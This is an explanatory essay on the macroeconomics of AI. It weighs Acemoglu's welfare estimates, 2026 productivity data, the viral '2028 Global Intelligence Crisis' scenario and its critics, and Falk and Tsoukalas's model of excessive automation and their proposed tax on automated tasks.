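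The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that organisations worldwide would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, about 0.2 percent of world output. If AI caused a quarter of that spending, the cost would be 0.05 percent of output. This is small next to a gain of 1.15 percent, but it leaves out the damage from successful attacks.

### Products that raise GDP and lower welfare

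The bank's security spending at least protects something. Acemoglu also considers new AI products that people buy or give their attention to but that leave them worse off. One of his examples is the design of algorithms to manipulate people online.

He estimates the harm using an experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average across the two apps, a student wanted about $53 to leave for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But students would have paid about $19 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A student who leaves alone misses what friends are saying, so even a student who dislikes the app wants to stay on it.

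The $53 is what the app appears to be worth when each user decides alone, and the $19 is what students lose because it exists. Dividing one by the other gives a loss of 36 cents for every dollar of apparent value. Acemoglu then supposes that harmful new AI products add 2 percent to GDP:

0.02 × 0.36 = 0.0072

Welfare would fall by 0.72 percent while GDP rose by 2 percent. (One draft of the paper misprints the loss as 0.072 percent.) In a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion, statisticians would record an extra $20 billion and people would be $7.2 billion worse off. Surveys of consumer surplus would record the $53 and also miss this harm.

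The logic is sound, and Bastiat made the same comparison. The students who refuse to leave the app are choosing in a world where it already exists, just as the bystanders are looking at a world where the window is already broken.

The numbers are much weaker. Acemoglu doesn't show that harmful products will reach 2 percent of GDP, and students' feelings about two social media apps are weak evidence about AI tools for translating letters or reading scans. The main criticism is that he leaves good new products out of his estimate because AI may also create bad ones, then calculates the harm from the bad ones without calculating the benefit of the good ones. Yet in his work with Restrepo, new tasks are a main reason why wages have grown despite automation.

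Counting both harmful and useful products can reverse the result. Suppose AI creates new products worth 4 percent of GDP, half of them harmful in Acemoglu's sense, and that each dollar spent on the other half benefits people by 50 cents more than it costs to produce. The harmful half lowers welfare by 0.72 percent and the useful half raises it by 1 percent, for a net gain of 0.28 percent. If the useful half brings a net benefit of only 20 cents per dollar, welfare falls by 0.32 percent. Acemoglu doesn't subtract the 0.72 percent from his forecast, and the figure is best read as a warning that new AI products could raise GDP while leaving people either better or worse off.

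### What official productivity figures can show

If AI is saving as much time as people say, output per hour should eventually rise faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported in November 2026 that American output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The agency revised its estimate to 2.4 percent on 8 December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

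| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, and at about the average rate since World War II. The improvement began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of it.

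According to Bick and colleagues' survey, AI saved 1.6 percent of American working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later. If people had spent all the additional hours saved on equally valuable work, AI would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth that year. It would have added much less if most of that time went on breaks and repairs.

Half a percentage point is hard to see in these statistics. The December revision alone moved the annual figure by 0.3 points and raised the single quarter's growth rate from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of the hours Americans worked in 2024 and 2025, which raises measured productivity even if output is unchanged. With that change and one more quarter of data, productivity growth since 2019 went from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

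Productivity growth in a single quarter is an even less reliable measure of AI's contribution, because anyone who credits AI with a rise must also explain a later fall. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked growth of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. Quartz (2026) reported that growth two quarters later was 0.3 percent, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8 percent.

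Output per hour can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how useful AI is. Companies that build data centres give each worker more equipment, which raises output per hour but not total factor productivity. A change in who is working can also raise the average. If a firm has eight experienced workers who each produce $60 an hour and two beginners who each produce $30, the average is $54. If it stops hiring beginners, the average rises 11 percent to $60, although the firm produces less and nobody has become better at the job.

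The data can test large forecasts better than small ones. Anthropic's first estimate implies that growth would nearly double, to between 3 and 4 percent a year, if AI reached the whole economy over a decade. Several years of growth at around 2 percent while AI use kept spreading would be strong evidence against that estimate. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect over any period, so steady 2 percent growth could not confirm it.

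## Testing the claim that AI layoffs destroy demand

Economists who forecast how much AI will add to output assume that someone will buy the extra output. Many people doubt this, arguing that workers who lose their jobs to AI will spend less, so companies that save money on staff will end up with fewer customers. When one firm's layoffs reduce sales at other firms, economists call the loss a demand externality.

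### The 2028 scenario

The best-known version of this claim is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay by the investment analyst James van Geelen and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They published it in February 2026 as a memo from June 2028, and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the real market dip that week may have been the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

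In the scenario, companies lay off office staff because AI does their work more cheaply. The former staff spend less, so other companies lose sales and buy more AI to cut their own costs. The essay describes this as a loop with "no natural brake". One product manager loses a $180,000 job at the software company Salesforce and, after six months of searching, drives for Uber for $45,000. So many people do the same that drivers' pay falls too.

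Van Geelen and Shah use "ghost GDP" to mean output that statisticians count but that "never circulates through the real economy". They imagine a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota doing the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, and point out that machines spend nothing on themselves. But machines don't receive any income either, because whatever customers pay for the cluster's work goes to its owners, lenders, power company and chip makers.

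In another of their examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

| $ million a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| AI suppliers | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| Left for owners or customers | 0 | 15 | +15 |

Employees have lost $30 million and other people have gained $30 million. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the employees did. If employees spend 90 cents of each dollar and the recipients spend 50 cents, spending drops by $12 million. Spending does not fall if somebody borrows the extra money the recipients save and spends it on a factory or a house.

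The table leaves out the scenario's part about debt. American households owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and banks made those loans assuming borrowers would keep earning roughly the same. The product manager's mortgage payments stay the same when her pay falls by three-quarters. If enough people in her position stop paying, banks lose money and lend less to everyone. The American government depends heavily on taxes on pay, so its revenue also falls just as more people need help.

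### The reply from Citadel Securities

Two days after the essay appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities answered it in *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). His central argument is that GDP by definition equals consumption plus investment plus government spending plus net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. He concludes that output can't surge while total spending collapses.

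The rule is correct, but it proves less than Flight suggests. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so the sum balances even in the quarter when a slump begins. It also balances if companies build data centres while most households cut back. Van Geelen and Shah's scenario doesn't break the rule, because output in it eventually shrinks, with a recession by the second quarter of 2027.

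Flight's other arguments are stronger. Lower costs lead either to lower prices, which let customers buy more, or to higher profits. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend, invest or pay tax on it. Voters would expect governments to respond to mass unemployment. Replacing office workers on a large scale would also take far more computing power than companies use now. That would raise the price of computing and make some workers cheaper than machines again.

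He then says that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. An ordinary recession would require much less. Recessions have started from much smaller shocks, and spending could fall for a year or two if many office workers lost pay at once and the central bank reacted late.

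In Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky offers some support for the scenario by pointing to "Engels' pause". This is the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. Allen thinks the American and British economies have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s. These episodes support van Geelen and Shah's claim that workers can miss out on growth, but they count against the claim that growth must then collapse, because output kept rising for decades in both periods.

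### Why firms might automate too much

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether firms would lay off too many people even if they all foresaw the lost sales. Their model has a number of firms, *N*, that sell to the same customers, including one another's workers. Take an hour of work that costs a firm $20 in wages (*w*) and $6 if AI does it (*c*). The firm's saving is

*s* = *w* − *c* = $14

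Suppose workers spend half of their pay on the goods these firms sell (*λ* = 0.5), and displaced workers get back 30 percent of their lost pay from new jobs, benefits or other sources (*η* = 0.30). The firms together then lose sales of

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × 20 = $7

for every hour they automate. These proportions come from one of the paper's own illustrations.

When *N* firms share a market, each keeps everything it saves by automating but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales. With seven firms, a firm that automates an hour of work saves $14 and loses $1 of its own sales, while its six rivals together lose the other $6.

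Some work is harder to hand over to AI than other work. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises evenly from nothing for the easiest hour to $20 for the hardest (*k* = 20). If a firm automates a share *α* of its work, the last hour costs *kα* to fit in. The firm stops when that cost equals what the hour brings it:

*kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

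*kα* = *s* − *ℓ*, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

With very many firms, *ℓ*/*N* is close to zero, and each firm automates 14 ÷ 20 = 70 percent of its work. That is twice the 7 ÷ 20 = 35 percent that would be best for the firms jointly. With seven firms, each automates 65 percent. A monopolist would choose 35 percent because it would bear all the lost sales itself, so more competition makes the problem worse.

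The table shows the result for every 100 hours of work at each firm when there are many firms.

| | Nobody automates | Firms decide together | Each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours automated | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| Saved by using AI | $0 | $490 | $980 |
| Cost of fitting it in | $0 | −$122.50 | −$490 |
| Lost sales | $0 | −$245 | −$490 |
| Change in profit | $0 | +$122.50 | $0 |
| Change in workers' income | $0 | −$490 | −$980 |

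When each firm decides alone, owners earn the same as if nobody had bought AI, and workers lose $980. But no firm gains by holding back. If one firm stops at 35 hours while the rest automate 70, it still loses $490 in sales, saves only half as much, and ends up $122.50 worse off. If the others stop at 35 and one firm automates 70, that firm makes $245.

Automating 35 percent is best only for owners, because the calculation includes workers only as customers. Anyone who also cares about workers' income would choose less automation. The gap also grows if AI produces more per hour than a person does, because each firm then hopes to take customers from its rivals, but the gains cancel out when every firm automates.

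A machine that saves only a little money can leave every firm worse off than if it didn't exist. Suppose AI costs $15 an hour instead of $6 and costs nothing to integrate. Each firm saves $5 for every hour of work it automates, so it automates everything. But the firms together lose $7 of sales for each automated hour, so every firm ends up $2 an hour poorer.

### The proposed tax and the remedies that fall short

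Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose:

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

With many firms, the tax is $7 for each automated hour. It cuts a firm's saving from $14 to $7, so the firm stops automating at 35 percent of the work. The tax raises $245 for every 100 hours of work. If the government kept the money, each firm would be $122.50 worse off than if nobody had automated, so firms would probably oppose the tax unless they got the money back. Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend it on the displaced workers. If that raised the share of lost pay the workers recovered from 30 to 60 percent, lost sales would fall to $4 an hour and the tax could fall with them.

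They compare the tax with several other policies. Using the same figures and seven firms, the results are:

| Policy | Share each firm automates | Best share for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| All profits go to workers | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% for those four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
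| Displaced workers recover 60% of lost pay | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of $6 per automated hour | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income, paid equally to people with and without jobs, raises every firm's sales but doesn't change the $14 a firm saves or the $1 it loses by automating one more hour. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because a firm that keeps 70 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Sharing profits with workers brings some spending back to the shops, but no firm would do it voluntarily, because most of the extra sales would go to its rivals.

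An agreement among firms is hard to sustain because each firm gains by breaking it and rivals can't easily check how much of a firm's work AI does. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff doesn't help much, since the firms that lose the sales aren't part of the negotiation.

Retraining and wage insurance work better because they raise the share of pay that displaced workers recover. If workers recover all of it, *ℓ* is zero and firms choose the jointly best amount of automation without a tax. If their new jobs pay more than the old ones, firms automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy.

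### What happens to the saved wages

In the model's basic version, neither the firms' owners nor the companies that supply the AI spend any of their extra profit on the goods these firms sell. This is like assuming that Jacques saves a franc with his ropes and weights and puts it in a drawer. So the model doesn't refute Bastiat, who assumed that somebody spends the franc.

Falk and Tsoukalas relax the assumption in an extension. If AI costs nothing to integrate, owners make up for all the lost sales when they spend *ℓ*/*s* of their profits on these goods. In the example that is 7 ÷ 14, or half, the same share that workers spend. If integration is costly, owners who spend half their profits narrow the gap only from 30 percentage points to 26 with seven firms, and hardly at all with many, because the cost of integrating AI uses up nearly all the saving on the last few hours automated and leaves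 owners little to spend.

But engineers and consultants receive the money that firms pay to install the AI, just as computing companies receive the $6 an hour. The whole $20 that used to go to the worker still goes to somebody. If the recipients spent half of it on the firms' goods, as the worker did, sales wouldn't fall. The externality therefore depends on the new recipients spending less than the workers did, or spending it somewhere else.

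The model also measures losses in dollars rather than goods. AI does the same work as the people it replaces, so firms produce as much as before. When customers have less money, prices fall until everything sells. The displaced workers can buy less and everyone else can buy more, but the total quantity of goods sold stays the same. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains in real consumption when AI makes output more plentiful, because each dollar then buys more.

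The calculation for society in the same example excludes sales. It counts the value of whatever the displaced workers do instead, minus the cost of the computing and of integrating it. The second row below assumes that 30 percent of the displaced workers find equally good work and the rest are idle, with free time worth a third of their old pay.

| Change in wealth per 100 hours at each firm | 35 hours automated | 70 hours automated |
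|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers find work worth $20 an hour | +$367.50 | +$490 |
| 30 percent do and the rest stay idle | +$41 | −$163 |

If everyone finds equally good work, the 70 percent that firms choose is also best for society, as Bastiat would have expected. If most people stay idle, firms automate too much. So Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion can hold without their mechanism. The loss comes from idle workers, as with the clerk whom a company replaced with $19 software, and would occur even if nobody's sales fell.

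The 30 percent is therefore the most important number in the example, and it looks pessimistic for past layoffs. The long-serving men whom Davis and von Wachter studied lost about 8 percent of their pay on average over twenty years if they were laid off when unemployment was below 5 percent. With that figure, *ℓ* is 80 cents and the jointly best share is 66 percent, close to the 70 percent that firms choose. Those laid off in a recession lost 39 percent of their pay in the first year, which gives a best share of about 50 percent. We can't infer from either figure what would happen if AI displaced people from most kinds of office work at once, when few other employers would be hiring for jobs they could do.

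### What prices, investment and policy would do

Prices adjust less smoothly in practice than in the model. Restaurants that lose customers may keep their prices and cut their staff's hours instead. Output then falls, and the staff spend less, which sets off the multiplier in reverse. In this respect the model understates the danger. Falling prices can also do harm, because people's debts don't fall with them.

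Investment can replace the missing consumption. Flight put AI investment at $650 billion in early 2026, about 2 percent of GDP. If one percentage point of national income, about $325 billion, moves from workers to owners, and owners spend 40 cents less of each dollar than workers do, consumption falls by $130 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. Van Geelen and Shah imagine workers' share falling by ten points in four years, from 56 to 46 percent. At the same spending gap, that would lower consumption by 4 percent of GDP, twice Flight's figure for AI investment.

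A shift of that size could cause a recession if nothing replaced the spending. But in the scenario, companies put their record profits "right back into AI compute". That money still circulates, because it pays builders, electricians and chip makers, although some of it goes abroad. The greater danger would come later, if companies stopped building data centres while workers' share of income stayed low.

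The central bank could then cut interest rates. Van Geelen and Shah reply that AI could still do a $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month. They are right that a cut wouldn't bring back her job, but lower rates make mortgages and business loans cheaper, so more people build houses and open shops, which creates other jobs. This works as long as there are jobs that people do more cheaply than machines.

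Monetary policy also weakens the link between one firm's layoffs and another firm's sales. If layoffs had lowered spending in late 2026, the Federal Reserve could have raised rates by less than investors expected, and total spending would have been about the same. The demand externality is a problem mainly when the central bank reacts too slowly or has no room left to cut rates.

Governments can also send money directly to households, and tax profits or consumption if taxes on pay bring in less. In the scenario, Congress argues over such plans while unemployment climbs. Brady (2026), in *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*, is more hopeful because every consumer in a democracy also has a vote. Voters can force a response but can't guarantee a quick one, and a year of 10 percent unemployment does lasting damage to the people who lose their jobs.

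### What the data showed by late 2026

Van Geelen and Shah described the autumn of 2026 in some detail, so readers can check the scenario against what happened.

| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings in October | below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | about 1.7 | about 0.9 |
| Pay after inflation | falling for most of the year | down 0.7% over the year to November |
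| GDP growth before adjusting for inflation | mid-to-high single digits | 8.0% annual rate in the second quarter |
| Output per hour | fastest growth since the 1950s | up 2.4% over the year |

They were right about pay and about growth before adjusting for inflation, but neither is strong evidence for their theory. Much of that growth was inflation, as consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in the second quarter (BEA, 2026). High inflation also lowers real pay. The scenario's main claim was that employers would need far fewer people, and the data on job openings don't support that.

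Demand was growing too. BEA found that private spending on consumption and fixed investment, adjusted for inflation, rose at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the second quarter. According to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), consumer spending, investment and government spending all contributed to growth in the third quarter. The agency first estimated that growth at 3.4 percent and later raised the estimate to 4.3 percent.

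Workers' share of income did fall. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees' pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) mislabels the figure as a share of GDP, which measures the same economy by adding up spending instead of income.

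The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures workers' share differently and gets a higher number. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that this share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been 63.9 percent in early 2000. Neither figure can safely be compared with the scenario's 46 percent, because van Geelen and Shah start from 56 percent in 2024 and don't explain their measure. The decline also began well before chatbots existed, so AI can't be its only cause.

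A low share of income going to workers therefore doesn't prove that AI layoffs are destroying demand. It does mean that households depend more on profits and on how widely they are distributed. That dependence would make a slowing economy more vulnerable to a sudden fall in investment.

Profits are a better test of the layoff trap. Falk and Tsoukalas expect that if the trap were taking hold, profits would fall during mass layoffs, whereas cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Crosby reports that American corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale their model needs, and that their paper identifies a weakness in the economy, not a crisis under way. They suggest watching customer support, software services and banks' back offices, where many competing firms are adopting AI at once.

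Total consumer spending could still grow while poorer households struggle. In the scenario, the top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. If that is right and their spending grows by 4 percent, the total grows by more than 2 percent even if everyone else's spending stays flat. BEA's quarterly growth figures don't break down consumer spending by income, so strong growth doesn't show that most households are doing well. But if top earners do spend that much, the idea of ghost GDP is weaker, because money that reaches well-off people evidently does circulate.

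Measured spending can also be weak for a harmless reason, as with the letters that a chatbot translates almost for free. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* adds that AI can raise measured prices at the same time. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 for a simple contract and $2,000 for a difficult one. If clients have AI write the simple ones, the average price of the lawyer's remaining contracts rises, and statisticians may conclude that legal services have become more expensive.

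### Taxing robots and taxing AI

Economists proposed taxes on robots before Falk and Tsoukalas did, mostly to reduce inequality. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles studied workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to switch. They found that a government should tax robots only until those workers retire, because younger people can choose their occupations knowing what machines can do.

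An income tax treats two people who each earn $50,000 the same, even if a robot is about to lower one person's pay and raise the other's. A tax on robots can help the first at the second's expense, but Costinot and Werning (2023) show in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best robot tax may get smaller as automation spreads and inequality grows.

Both pairs of arguments work only if a government cares about who gains and who loses. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would make sense even to a government that cared only about profits, which makes their claim bolder and easier to test. If owners spend the savings, or if the central bank keeps total spending steady, most of the case for their tax disappears, but the case based on inequality remains.

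Setting the rate is difficult. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax set below the harm it is meant to correct leaves part of that harm untaxed. In the example with many firms, a tax of $3 instead of $7 would leave firms automating 55 percent of their work instead of 35 percent. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that even a rough tax helps, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the harm. The $3 tax would cut the owners' loss from $122.50 to $40 per 100 hours.

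The same arithmetic applies to a tax that is too high. If displaced workers recover all their lost pay, the best share is 70 percent, and a $7 tax that stops firms at 35 percent costs $122.50 per 100 hours. This is the same amount the owners lose in the original example with no tax.

The government would also have to count automated tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what firms buy, but an invoice for computing doesn't show whether a company uses an AI system to replace a clerk, to answer questions that nobody used to answer, or both. A tax on all computing, like the one van Geelen and Shah imagine Congress considering, would also fall on uses that replace nobody. If only one country taxed automation, firms could move the work abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest adjusting the tax at the border, as some governments do with carbon.
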